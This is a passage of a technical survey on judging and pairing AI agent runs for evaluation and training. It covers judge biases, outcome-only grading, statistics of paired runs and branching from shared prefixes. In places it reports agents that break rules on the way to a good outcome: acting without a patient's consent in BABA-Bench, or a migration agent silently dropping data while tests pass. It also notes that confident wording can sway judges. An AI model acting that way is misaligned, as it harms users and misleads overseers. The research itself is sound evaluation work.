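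With ten runs by GPT-5 instead, 159 tasks had both successful and failed runs. Behavior Judge picked a run that passed OSWorld's scripts on 78.4% of them. A random pick would have passed on roughly 62%, judging by how much the selection raised the overall success rate.

The researchers then inspected the 35 picks the scripts had rejected and found that only 12 were wrong. The other 23 had solved the task in a way the scripts didn't expect. Counting those as correct raised the accuracy to 92.8%. The inspection covered only rejected picks, so it could only raise the figure. If the scripts also accepted some bad runs, the true accuracy is lower than 92.8%.

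### The bias towards richer accounts

Eight of the 12 wrong picks came from mistakes in the accounts. In one case, the model missed a minus sign and recorded the agent's vibrancy setting for a photo as 17 instead of −17. The judge sees only the first and last screenshots, so it has little chance of correcting such an error.

The other four came from the way the agent divides its work. It can operate the desktop itself or call a second agent that writes code. One user asked it to hide spreadsheet rows containing "N/A". In one run, the code hid the rows, and the agent confirmed this and stopped. In another, the agent didn't notice that the code had worked and started again on the desktop. This produced a longer series of reasonable-sounding facts, and the judge chose that run.

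The code's work takes up one step in the account, however much it achieves. An account's length therefore depends on how the agent worked as well as what it accomplished. Two siblings that use the same method will have accounts of similar length, so the length bias should matter most when their methods differ.

### When comparison misleads

Other experiments favour separate scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues asked four open models to judge pairs of chat answers, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more confident, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its facts. The models switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when comparing side by side, but in only 9% when scoring each answer separately. The side-by-side comparisons had shown each pair in both orders, so swapping the order does not protect against this.

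In another test, judges were told to consider only whether the answers followed the formatting instructions, and both answers in each pair followed all of them. Judges scoring each answer alone gave both the same score in 85 to 93% of pairs, but judges comparing them side by side called a tie in only 2 to 7%.

Landesberg treats ties as lost information, which is right for the 3,662 pairs in that study because one answer in each pair was better. Tripathi and colleagues treat ties as the correct verdict, which is right for their formatting test because neither answer was better.

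The two findings can conflict when the runs are close in quality. Suppose a careful run deserves 4.2 on a five-point scale and a sloppy run deserves 3.6. A judge that grades each run alone in whole numbers gives both a 4, while a side-by-side judge picks the careful run. Now suppose a confident closing message makes the sloppy run look 0.8 points better than it is. The side-by-side judge compares 4.4 with 4.2 and picks the sloppy run, but the separate grades still tie because rounding hides small differences, whether they are real or not. If the sloppy run deserved only 2, both judges would pick the careful run despite the message.

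The conflict is therefore limited to pairs where a distracting feature outweighs the difference in quality, which fits both sets of results. Landesberg's side-by-side judge was right on 66% of the pairs with the smallest differences and 94% of those with the largest. Tripathi and colleagues gave a more confident tone to answers that broke instructions, and this reduced side-by-side accuracy most when the answer broke only one or two of the three instructions.

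Behavior Judge worked under favourable conditions. On the 159 tasks, it compared a successful run with a failed one, which is a large difference, and the accounts it read left out the agents' confident messages. The remaining distracting feature, the length of the account, did mislead it.

Ordinary pairs of runs often end more alike. In *MetaCurate* (2026), which selects coding runs for training, all attempts had the same outcome on 1,275 of 1,415 problems. When two runs both succeed, a side-by-side judge will usually still name a winner, perhaps based on tone. This matters little for picking one good run, but training on such choices can teach an agent to sound confident.

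Runs that take different routes are more likely to differ in success, but also in length and tone, so how far apart they are doesn't settle whether to compare them side by side or score each alone. Tripathi and colleagues studied chat answers and models that are now old, and current judges of agent runs may be less easily distracted. A developer can check this by rewriting the closing messages of losing runs and counting how often the verdict changes.

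### Judging only the end state

If the judge sees only the files and databases each run left behind, tone can't influence it, and it doesn't matter how different the routes were. Sibling runs start from the same state, so the developer can list what each one changed since the fork and have the judge compare the two lists. However, the judge can't see anything a run did that left no trace in the end state.

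Anthropic advises developers to grade what an agent produced rather than the path it took. Agents often find valid routes that a test's designer did not foresee, and a test that requires specific tool calls in a fixed order would fail those runs. Anthropic also recommends giving partial credit, using a separate judge for each dimension, and letting a judge answer "Unknown". Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also warns against enforcing a rigid sequence on complex tasks. It recommends checking whether the agent solved the problem "successfully and safely", and safety may depend on the path the agent took.

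The main objection is that an agent can do harm on the way to a good end state. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient get care. A program checked each action as the agent took it. Of the 921 runs that achieved every required outcome, 254 (28%) broke a rule. In 164 of those, the agent acted without a permission it needed, such as the patient's consent. The end state wouldn't reveal this, since a patient's walker can arrive whether or not the patient consented. Claude Opus 5 was well ahead of Grok 4.6 on outcomes alone (81.6% against 66.0%), but both scored 52.5% when a run also had to follow the rules.

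Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found violations in 27 to 78% of the runs that a customer-service benchmark had counted as successes, across three models. They argue that a serious violation should cancel a success, so that good marks elsewhere can't make up for it.

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that 48 of 58 runs with a perfect outcome score broke at least one procedural rule, but not every violation is serious. One frequent violation was sending the user a message and calling a tool in the same turn, which need not affect the result. A high count of broken rules is a strong argument against outcome grading only if the rules protect someone.

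Developers can check for harmful actions without dictating how an agent completes its task. BABA-Bench limits what an agent may do at each step but allows any order of steps within those limits. An example test from Anthropic requires an agent that handles refunds to verify the customer's identity. A shop could let its agent choose between restoring and patching, but forbid it to delete a column without checking what the column contains.

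### The migration under two procedures

Suppose the shop first uses condensed accounts, which list facts about each run. There are no screenshots to compare, so each fact would describe a command and its effect on the database. Run A gets 20 facts about restoring the backup, converting tables and comparing their contents. Run B gets eight, the last of which is that the tests passed.

The label then depends on one of those eight facts. If the model that writes them compares the columns before and after each command, it will record that the new table has no order notes, and the judge will probably choose run A. If it is given only the command and a success message, it will write that the agent converted the table. The judge then compares a finished migration with an unfinished one, with no sign of damage in either, and run B looks better. The bias towards richer accounts could still lead the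 judge to choose run A. The developer can test for this by condensing run A's 20 facts to eight and asking again.

Now suppose a judge scores each run alone on three criteria, from 1 to 5.

| Criterion | Run A | Run B, if the judge finds the loss | Run B, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old data kept | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Tables converted | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Shop software works | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 15 |

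Run B wins by three points if the judge misses the data loss, but the totals tie if the judge finds it, even though the runs differ on every criterion. A rule that cancels the success of any run that loses data would break the tie in run A's favour. But the owner would have to decide how much loss counts as serious, because of cases like the blank test record.

An engineer who has done migrations could make the first criterion easier to check by basing it on a column search like Nguyen and colleagues' script. The shop could also run that search on both databases and attach the results to the two condensed accounts before asking for a comparison, so that the judge would know about the missing notes whichever route each agent took.

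## Choosing which runs to pair

The developer chooses which pairs of runs the judge sees. Ten runs of the migration make 45 possible pairs. If three of those runs lost data, 21 pairs set a damaged database against an intact one, 21 have two intact databases, and three have two damaged ones. A column search on both databases can already distinguish damaged from intact, so an engineer will probably add more by labelling pairs in which both runs kept all the data but differ in speed or completeness.

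### Clips that began in different states

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to compare short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, fitted a reward model to the answers and trained agents on it. They did not assume that they could reset the system to any state, so the two clips in a pair generally began in different states. They noted that this makes a choice harder to interpret. Someone may prefer a clip because the robot moved well, or because it was already upright when the clip began. With 700 labels per task, the robots still did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward.

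Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to answer. They found that with very short clips, people needed a while to understand the situation, so cutting a clip further saved little time. With longer clips, the time to answer grew in proportion to length. They aimed for the shortest clip in that proportional range. The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. The same trade-off would favour much longer stretches for agent runs, because an annotator may need minutes to understand a half-migrated database before judging a single step. *SP3O* points out that nobody had given a theoretical justification for preferring short segments to full-length runs.

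Later studies often pair runs that have the same starting point. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people compare clips with the same start, goal and obstacles. Developers of software agents can usually do this too, since copying a database is easier than returning a robot to an earlier position.

### What two runs can have in common

| Held equal | Explanation it rules out | Price of the match |
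|---|---|---|
| Task | One task was easier | No evidence on how runs of different tasks compare |
| Starting state | One run began in a better position | A fresh copy of the environment for every run |
| Tools | One agent had a command that the other lacked | No evidence on which tools help |
| Budget | One agent had more steps or time | Slow, careful agents may not finish |
| Agent | One model was stronger | No ranking of agents |
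| Length | The judge favours longer or shorter runs | Fewer natural pairs |

Sibling runs have the same task and starting state, and usually the same tools and agent. Two runs by the same agent are suitable for training because both contain choices that agent makes. Ranking agents requires runs by different agents.

An unequal budget can decide a comparison on its own. The shop's run A stopped at its step limit with the work nearly done. An agent that worked the same way but had ten more steps would have finished and looked better.

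Length differs from the other rows because the agent produces it. Suppose careful migrations usually take 20 steps and careless ones take 8. A pair of equal length then contains either an unusually quick careful run or an unusually slow careless one, perhaps one that spent 12 steps repairing its own errors. Matching on length makes sense for testing a judge, since the judge can't then use length as a shortcut, but it distorts the comparison between careful and careless work. To compare those, a developer should not match on length, and should check afterwards how often the longer run won.

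### Fewer tasks for the same precision

Matching on the task also saves runs when a developer compares two agents on average. Let A and B be the two agents' scores on a task drawn at random. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

If the agents work on different tasks, the covariance between their scores is zero. If they work on the same tasks and tend to find the same ones hard, the covariance is positive, and the variance of the difference between their scores falls. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction and recommends pairing whenever two models face the same questions.

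Suppose each agent succeeds on 80% of its tasks, scoring 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Each agent's scores then have a standard deviation of 0.4 and a variance of 0.16. Without pairing, the difference between the two agents' scores has a variance of 0.32. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.6, their covariance is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096, and the variance of the difference drops to 0.32 − 2 × 0.096 = 0.128. The number of tasks needed for a given precision is proportional to this variance, so the developer needs 2.5 times as many tasks without pairing. Measuring the difference to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 490 tasks per agent without pairing and about 200 with it.

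When both agents' scores have the same variance, pairing reduces the variance of their difference by a factor of 1 / (1 − correlation). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured this reduction for many pairs of models and agents, including agents on SWE-bench Verified. As a rule of thumb, a paired difference had about the same variance as one model's scores, which is half the variance of an unpaired difference. That implies a correlation of about 0.5 and a reduction by a factor of 2.

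Pairing reduces variance less as runs diverge. Miller splits a score into the agent's average on that task and the luck of a particular run. Two agents' averages can move together, because a hard task is hard for both. Their luck is independent, since the file one agent happens to open first doesn't affect what the other opens. Suppose the developer switches to longer tasks, where early accidents have more time to matter, and both agents now succeed 60% of the time. Each variance rises to 0.24. If the covariance stays at 0.096, the variance of the paired difference is 0.288. Pairing now reduces the variance by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.5, and the developer needs 2.25 times as many tasks as before for the same precision.

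Luck also limits how much pairing helps. Suppose two agents have the same chance of success as each other on every task, and those chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks. From Miller's figures, the chances have a variance of 1/12 and luck adds 1/6. The correlation between the agents' scores is therefore only 1/3, even though the same tasks are hard for both, and pairing reduces the variance of the estimated difference between them by a factor of 1.5. If each agent attempts every task four times and the developer averages the scores, the variance from luck falls to 1/24, the correlation rises to 2/3 and the factor becomes 3.

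Real agents' results vary a lot by chance between attempts on the same task. Wang compared two training runs of one model that started from the same checkpoint, using SWE-bench Verified. After pairing, the error due to the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the error due to random variation between attempts. Averaging 36 attempts per task would let a developer detect differences about a quarter as large as those detectable with one attempt per task.

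*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the same mean difference between two systems can come from small gains on most tasks, a few large reversals, or each system solving a different subset of tasks. A developer can tell these cases apart by recording the difference for each task.

The formula also assumes independent tasks, but the 45 pairs from ten runs of one migration are far from independent because they share runs, a database and its pitfalls. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) adds a term for questions that come in related clusters. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled after accounting for the clusters. You will usually learn more about an agent from ten migrations with a few labelled pairs each than from one migration with 45.

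### Equal conditions in live arenas

Users of a live arena bring their own tasks, so the arena has to match runs afresh each time. Kovuru and Jannu describe how CoArena, which they are building, is meant to do this. Their figures are illustrative rather than measured, so the paper is useful mainly as a list of precautions.

Both agents receive the same instruction, files, tool descriptions, step limit and time limit. They start at the same time because a website may change between morning and afternoon. Each works in its own new virtual machine so that neither alters what the other finds, though one can still affect the other if both log in to the same outside account. CoArena leaves a comparison out of the ratings if the step limits differed, an outage stopped one side from producing a run, the user ended one side early, or visible text revealed a model's name.

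The arena sends a random share of comparisons to three judges instead of one. It selects them when it creates the comparison, before anyone knows how hard the runs will be to judge. Agreement among these judges is therefore measured on ordinary pairs, unlike agreement on a benchmark that has dropped its unclear cases. A side wins only if it gets more votes than the other side and more than the ties and "both unacceptable" votes combined. The result counts as one comparison, so a pair judged by three people has no more influence on the ratings than a pair judged by one.

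*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports user votes on agents that analyse data. A user uploads a dataset with a question and picks one model, and the platform adds a second. Both models run in the same software framework, and the user compares their reports without seeing the models' names. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models.

The match covers task, data and tools but not running time or the length of the report. The analysis that took longer won 69.3% of the time. This could partly be because stronger models also work longer, so Sun and colleagues adjusted for model identity and eight other features. A longer running time, more figures and more tables each still raised the odds of winning by 58 to 68% per standard deviation, while more words or pages had no clear effect of their own. When users gave reasons, 60.9% named completeness, 48.5% accuracy and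 only 11.1% speed. The votes don't show whether longer runs won because they contained more useful work or because they looked thorough. If they contained more useful work, matching on running time would have hidden a real advantage.

Three model judges labelled 500 of the same pairs and agreed with the users on 66 to 67% of them. Users chose the report with more figures more often than the models did, and the models leaned towards runs with more tool calls. On 37 pairs, the models agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users picked the more correct report in 40.5% of these, compared with 68 to 78% for the models. The models' share is high partly because they had also judged which report was more correct. Still, even under equal conditions, charts are easier to notice than a statistical error, just as the shop's owner would see a working shop before noticing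 that the order notes are gone.

### Pairs that a judge can tell apart

CoArena's design favours pairs of agents with similar ratings. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one comparison gives about the difference between two ratings is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first agent wins. This is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one agent wins 90% of the time, so a developer needs almost three of these lopsided matches to learn as much as from a single even match.

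Two equally strong agents can produce a pair of runs that is easy to judge. If one clearly succeeds at a task and the other clearly fails, anyone can label the pair, even though nobody could have predicted the winner. Judging takes more effort when the better run is still unclear after the judge has read both.

Methods that search for informative pairs can select many pairs with no clear answer. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) still finds tasks where choosing pairs by disagreement does worse than choosing them at random. One likely reason is that reward models also disagree about pairs with no clear answer.

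*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated robots and a simulated judge that skipped a pair when the two clips earned nearly the same reward. The judge could answer only 13 to 32% of pairs chosen by disagreement, depending on the task, compared with 36 to 50% for a plain baseline. CLARIFY raised the share to between 47 and 76%. It trains a network to represent each clip as a point in space, placing clips closer together if the judge could not tell them apart and farther apart if it could. It then favours pairs whose distance is similar to that of earlier pairs with clear answers, and uses disagreement only to choose among those.

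Real people also found CLARIFY's pairs easier to compare. On clips of a walking robot, they answered 63% of its pairs, and 87% of those answers matched the true reward. For pairs chosen by disagreement, they answered 53%, and 67% of those answers matched. These figures are rough because they come from three repetitions with 100 labels each.

Taking only the clearest pairs lowered the trained robot's success rate from 77.5% to 61.3% at turning a dial and from 68.0% to 48.6% on a sweeping task. Mu and colleagues suspect that these pairs were too similar to one another. *SPEAR* (2026), which uses model judges that may abstain, multiplies a pair's expected informativeness by the chance that the judge can tell the clips apart. It doesn't just take the top-ranked pairs, because many of them would give the judge nearly the same question.

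Robot clips that look alike usually have similar value, and CLARIFY relies on this. It is often untrue of agent runs. Two migrations that convert the tables in a different order have very different logs but may leave the same database. A copy of run A with one extra command that drops the order notes has almost the same log but a much worse result. Run A and a near miss like this, similar to those in Plan-RewardBench, make a good training pair if the judge catches the fault, because the label can hardly reflect anything else. A preference for run A over run B could reflect the notes, the backup, the longer log or the checks along the way, so a reward model needs many other pairs to learn which of these mattered.

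Conflicting criteria cause a different problem. If annotators answer "can't compare" for the shop's runs A and B, CLARIFY's training would pull the two points together, treating an unfinished migration and a lossy one as nearly the same. The developer should pull points together only for ties, which is another reason to record ties and incomparable runs separately.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) chooses pairs more directly, by looking for runs that differ on features whose importance the robot doesn't yet know. The shop's instructions already establish that losing data is bad, but they may not specify how many extra steps a finished table is worth. The developer would then pair two runs that kept all the data, one faster and the other more complete.

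### Schedules for a group of runs

Ranking a group of runs by comparing every pair soon requires many comparisons, since eight runs make 28 pairs and 16 make 120. *ArenaRL* compares five schedules for pairing runs during training, when every new batch needs a ranking.

Its preferred schedule first creates one run without random sampling and compares each of the others with it. The scores give a provisional order. The runs then enter a knockout tournament in which the highest-ranked run meets the lowest-ranked, so that the two best runs are unlikely to eliminate each other early. For eight runs, this takes seven comparisons to set the order and seven for the tournament.

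The researchers trained a travel-planning agent with each schedule on groups of eight. The table gives the share of comparisons, excluding ties, that the trained agent won against a fixed set of reference runs.

| Schedule | Comparisons for eight runs | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% |
| Compare each run with one reference run | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (runs with equal records meet) | 12 | 28.3% |
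| Double elimination, random start | 14 | 30.2% |
| Knockout with provisional order | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

The knockout came within 0.4 points of comparing every pair, using half as many comparisons. Double elimination used just as many comparisons as the knockout and did slightly worse, which suggests that a good provisional order helps. With 250 test questions, though, gaps of two or three points could easily be chance.

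Increasing the group size helped more than changing the schedule. With 16 runs per group, the win rate rose to 41.8%, while two established training methods that score each run alone reached 16.4% and 17.2%. This gap overstates the benefit of comparing runs, because ArenaRL's judge read the reasoning and tool calls as well as the final answer, and the judge for the other methods read only the final answer. One of the two judges in the final evaluation had also been the judge during training.

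Schedules matter more when preferences form a cycle, as the majority's did for runs A, B and D. In a knockout among these three, whichever run skips the first match wins. For example, if A meets B first, B beats A and then loses to D. Comparing every pair shows the cycle, because each run gets one win.

Turning a ranking into rewards also discards how much better one run was than another. *ArenaRL* gives a reward of 1 to the best run in a group, 0 to the worst, and evenly spaced values to the rest. Eight almost identical migrations would receive the same spread of rewards as eight that ranged from perfect to disastrous. The developer can limit this problem by allowing ties, or by skipping groups whose order keeps reversing when the comparisons are repeated.

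### Pairs from different tasks

All of this assumes that the two runs in a pair attempt the same task. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) question that assumption for chat answers in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't require two answers to the same prompt, and comparisons across prompts may even produce better labels.

The argument assumes that annotators make fewer mistakes when the difference in quality is larger. Two answers by one model to the same prompt are often about equally good. Answers to different prompts differ more on average, because the model handles some prompts better than others. Suppose annotators correctly label 67.5% of pairs that share a prompt. If the variance in average quality between prompts is three times the variance within a prompt, the total variance across prompts is four times the variance within one.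 The paper's formula then gives an accuracy of 77.8% for pairs from different prompts.

In the experiments, reward models trained on 40,000 pairs of answers to different prompts picked better answers than those trained on 40,000 same-prompt pairs, across six language models and two datasets. The advantage was largest when the two answers to each prompt were close in quality, and it shrank when the researchers paired the best of ten answers with the worst. Randomly drawn same-prompt pairs resembled the close pairs, so this weakness of same-prompt pairs is probably common.

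Whether to pair runs of the same task depends on the aim. A developer measuring the gap between two agents wants to remove differences in difficulty, because they are noise. A reward model has to score runs of every task, and same-task labels don't determine how its scores compare across tasks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt changes none of the predicted preferences within that prompt. Such a constant doesn't affect which of ten migrations scores highest, but it can affect which runs a developer keeps when applying the same score threshold to every task. Comparisons across tasks could help determine these constants.

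To compare agent runs from different tasks, an annotator would first need a common scale for judging, say, whether a migration that lost old notes is better or worse than a flight booked for the wrong day. Sun, Shen and Ton got their labels from existing reward models, with simulated mistakes, so every answer already had a score. Human annotators may have no such score. The value of the starting state also doesn't cancel out when the runs start from different states, so a perfect typo correction could beat an imperfect repair of a broken database. A reward model trained on such labels might learn to recognise easy tasks instead of good work.

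The paper also proposes training a classifier to label each answer a winner or a loser. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) objects that an answer's label may depend on the answer it is paired with. For example, Run B would win against an abandoned migration but lose to a complete one.

The amount of reading would also have to stay manageable, because annotators would need to understand two unrelated environments for every label. If that tired them, they could lose the accuracy gained from larger differences between runs. Migrations of different shops' databases would be a sensible place to start, because the criteria stay the same and only the difficulty changes. The developer could devote equal annotator hours to same-database and cross-database pairs, train a reward model on each set, and see which model better predicts engineers' choices between new runs on a single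 database.

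## Branching runs from a shared prefix

A developer can also pair runs that share both their task and their opening steps, as the shop's runs A and B do. The developer can create such pairs on purpose by saving the state of the database and letting the agent continue from it more than once.

### From a fork to a label

The procedure has five steps:

1. Let the agent run once, saving the environment's state along the way, and choose a fork point.
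2. Restore the saved state, together with everything the agent had read and written up to then.
3. Let the agent continue from there several times.
4. Stop each continuation, either when it finishes or at some earlier point.
5. Compare the siblings.

This comparison is narrower than one between two unrelated runs because it only tests which action is better for this agent to take next in this state. Q(s, a) is the average final result if the agent takes action a in state s and then continues as usual. If continuations that begin by restoring the backup end better on average than those that begin by patching, then Q(s, restore) is higher than Q(s, patch), and restoring is the better next decision. A more careful agent might patch safely, and the same agent might do better to patch if the script had failed on only one table.

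A single pair of siblings is weaker evidence, because each result also depends on what the agent did after the decision. *SIPO* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from training a search agent. Three siblings shared 1,096 tokens of history and had to find out which part of Brooklyn the drummer Peter Criss grew up in. Each made one more search. One searched for "Brooklyn - Peter Criss", got the description of a crime film and answered Brownsville. Another searched for "Brooklyn section Brooklyn, Peter Criss", got the drummer's biography and correctly answered Williamsburg. The third answered Park Slope. A judge would rightly prefer the correct run, but its label would mostly reflect which wording happened to suit the search engine.

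Branching from a shared prefix is older than language-model agents. Trust Region Policy Optimization, a training method that Schulman and colleagues published in 2015, has a "vine" variant that returns a simulator to states along a run and tries several actions from each. VinePPO, from 2024, applies this to text. It estimates the value of an intermediate state by averaging the results of continuations from it, instead of using a separate network, according to *Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026). REFUEL, also from 2024, restarts a conversation at a shared turn, generates two continuations and trains the model on the difference between their rewards.

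### What the shared prefix removes

The law of total variance splits the variation in a run's result R at the fork state s:

Var(R) = Var(E[R | s]) + E[Var(R | s)]

The first term measures how much the agent's prospects differ between fork states, and the second measures how much results still vary once the state is fixed. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its migrations, scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the variance is 0.25. If half of all openings led to a state from which the agent succeeds 89% of the time, and the other half to a state from which it succeeds 11% of the time, about 0.15 of the variance would come from the prefix and the remaining 0.10 would arise after the fork.

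The difference between two independent runs has a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. Two siblings start from the same state, so they differ only in what happens afterward, and their difference has a variance of 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20.

He et al. use this argument to justify a training method. After the agent completes a run, the developer restores the environment to its state at several steps and lets the agent finish again from each. Each continuation's score is its result minus the average result of the other continuations from the same step. The established alternative, *GRPO* (group relative policy optimisation), compares each run with the average of independent runs of the same task. With branching, the variance in the size of the training updates was 42 to 58% of that under GRPO.

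In the example, the results of two siblings have a correlation of 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6. Fu and colleagues measured such correlations in 512 groups of branching runs by a search agent and found 0.39 for runs that shared their first step and 0.59 for runs that shared their first four steps. With a correlation of 0.39, the variance of the sibling difference in the example would be about 0.31 instead of 0.20, so an early fork removes less of the variance.

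He and colleagues prove that moving the fork later never increases this variance, but later forks aren't necessarily better. The 0.15 is noise when comparing decisions after the fork, but it is what you need to measure to judge whether the first ten steps were any good, and siblings contain none of it. Forking just before the last step would remove nearly all the variation and leave almost nothing to learn.

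For the same reason, siblings are a poor sample for measuring how often an agent succeeds. Fu and colleagues use a formula from survey sampling in which m siblings with correlation ρ provide as much information about the average as m / (1 + ρ(m − 1)) independent runs. Eight siblings with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about one and a half independent runs.

The remaining 0.10 also has two parts, one from the decision at the fork and one from everything after it. If the decision accounts for 0.02 and the later steps for 0.08, then 0.16 of the 0.20 in a sibling comparison comes from the later steps. Averaging four continuations of each option would reduce that 0.16 to 0.04.

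### Where to stop a branch

A developer can also reduce the influence of later steps by stopping the branches early. Three steps after the fork, the shop's agent has restored the backup in one branch and fixed an error or two in the other. A judge can read both in minutes. But neither branch has finished, and the order notes may still exist in both, so the judge has to guess what will happen next. Two judges may disagree just because one of them trusts the agent to patch carefully.

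Running the branches to the end makes it possible to find the loss. But the branches share only their start, so the judge again has to compare two runs that end in very different situations, which branching was meant to make easier.

Stopping each branch at an event is probably better than stopping it after a fixed number of steps. For the shop, the developer could stop each branch once the agent has dealt with the table that holds the order notes. Both branches would then have reached the point where a column search can reveal the damage, even if one took four steps and the other twelve.

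*TSBPO* (Yu, Mu and Zhang, 2026) combines short and long branches. It runs every branch to the end, but scores each stretch between one fork and the next by the average result of all the branches that continued from the end of that stretch. A human judge could do something similar by reading only the short stretch and checking how often the continuations from its end succeeded.

Yu and colleagues also keep the original step limit. If the limit is 30 and the run forks after step 10, each continuation gets 20 more steps. Giving new branches a full 30 would favour them over the original run.

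### Which step to fork at

He et al. compared several rules for choosing fork points on WebShop, a simulated online store where an agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. They measured the agent's uncertainty at each step by the entropy of its next-token distribution, which is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens.

| Fork points | Success after training |
|---|---|
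| Least uncertain steps | 60.8% |
| Random steps | 64.5% |
| Equally spaced steps | 65.2% |
| Most uncertain steps | 67.8% |
| Steps with the largest value differences, according to an extra network | 68.4% |

GRPO with independent runs reached 62.1%. The paper says in one place that it equalised the number of runs at 13 per task and in another at 8, but training without branches on about 13 runs reached only 62.4%. Each figure is an average over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.7 points, so the advantage of branching at uncertain steps over random ones is probably real, but the last two rows are too close to tell apart.

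Fu and colleagues, however, found that how improbable a text was under the model that had just generated it barely predicted whether siblings would end differently, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.11. He and colleagues looked at the start of a decision, while Fu and colleagues scored text that had already been generated, and an unusual sentence of reasoning can lead to an ordinary action. Mehta's results suggest the same, since the agents' runs often differed in wording but took few distinct sequences of actions. A developer could avoid this problem by sampling the next action several times at each step and forking where the actions differ.

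A fork should also fall between complete steps. Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried forking at a random token in the middle of a step. After training, the agent answered 22.2% of questions that require several searches, compared with 36.8% when forks fell between steps and 31.8% with no forks.

Yu and colleagues look for states where a new continuation might reverse the result so far. If all runs through a state have failed and each new one has a chance q of succeeding, the chance that at least one of k continuations succeeds is

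1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q = 0.2 and k = 4, this is 59%. The method estimates q from earlier runs and similar tasks, and runs at least four new continuations from each fork it opens. The trained agent succeeded on 96.6% of new tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, but no experiment isolates how much the choice of forks contributed.

Any rule for choosing where to branch can go out of date as the agent learns. *Optimizing What Policies Learn From (2026)* trains a controller to choose where to branch according to how much an intervention there helps the agent recover. When the researchers stopped updating the controller, its predictions got worse because the agent had changed, and the same level of uncertainty no longer implied the same benefit from intervening.

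Another natural place to fork is just before an irreversible action. *Revisable by Design (2026)* calls an action irreversible if nothing can undo its effect on the outside world, or if undoing it would cost too much. Later steps can't repair a bad decision of this kind, so it deserves more attention than most. The agent may also be quite confident when it makes one. In the shop, run B's agent assumed the column of notes was a leftover, so a rule that forks at uncertain steps could easily have missed that one. No published study appears to have compared forking before irreversible actions with forking at random or uncertain steps.

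People can also choose fork points by hand, but they may disagree about where a run went wrong. When several annotators for *LongRCA Bench* examined the same failure, the steps they blamed were 46 or more steps apart in a quarter of cases. If the fork comes after the real mistake, every sibling run inherits it. Forking at several points, including one well before the suspected step, reduces this risk.

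### Tree-GRPO

Ji and colleagues compared their branching method, *Tree-GRPO*, with independent runs that used the same amount of compute. Their agents answer questions using a search engine. For each question, the agent first makes M complete runs, each of which starts a tree. The program then picks N random steps in each tree and has the agent continue from each one to a final answer. It does this L times, which gives M(LN + 1) runs per question.

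A randomly chosen step is, on average, about halfway through a run, so a continuation takes about half as much compute as a complete run. With M = 2, N = 2 and L = 1, the developer gets six runs using about as much compute as four complete runs. The table shows the share of multi-search questions that a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, answered correctly after training. Where Ji and colleagues tried several tree shapes, the table shows the best result.

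| Budget per question, in complete runs | Independent runs | Branching runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.9% | 31.6% |
| 4 | 31.8% | 36.8% |
| 8 | 31.4% | 36.4% |
| 16 | 33.9% | 37.3% |

Branching with a budget of 4 did better than independent runs with a budget of 16. On questions that need only one search, branching's advantage shrank from 3.2 points at the smallest budget to 0.5 at the largest, because a two-step run has few places to fork.

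Of the five-point gain at a budget of 4, about two points come from having more runs and about three from comparing runs that share steps. Ji and colleagues also trained an agent on the branching runs but compared each run only with the average for the whole question, which raised the score from 31.8% to 33.8%. Adding a comparison with the average of the run's own tree raised it to 36.8%.

When each tree had three runs, comparing runs only within their own tree made training collapse, because an average of three runs is unreliable. With seven runs per tree, the method worked and reached 34.6%.

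It is unclear whether the advantage holds for larger models. Ji and colleagues measured an advantage of 1.4 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 3.5 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. Fu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family and got 39.8% with Tree-GRPO and 44.5% with ordinary GRPO. The two groups used different training settings, including the number of searches allowed, so neither result refutes the other.

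### The link to step-level preferences

Ji and colleagues also show that training on branching runs resembles training on preferences between next steps. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) is a common way to train on such preferences. It adjusts a model to make the preferred continuation more probable relative to the rejected one, without first training a reward model.

Suppose every continuation from a fork either wins, with reward 1, or loses, with reward 0, and the agent wins with probability p. With DPO's strength setting at 1, both methods then change the model in the same direction:

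weight × (gradient of log P(winning continuation) − gradient of log P(losing continuation))

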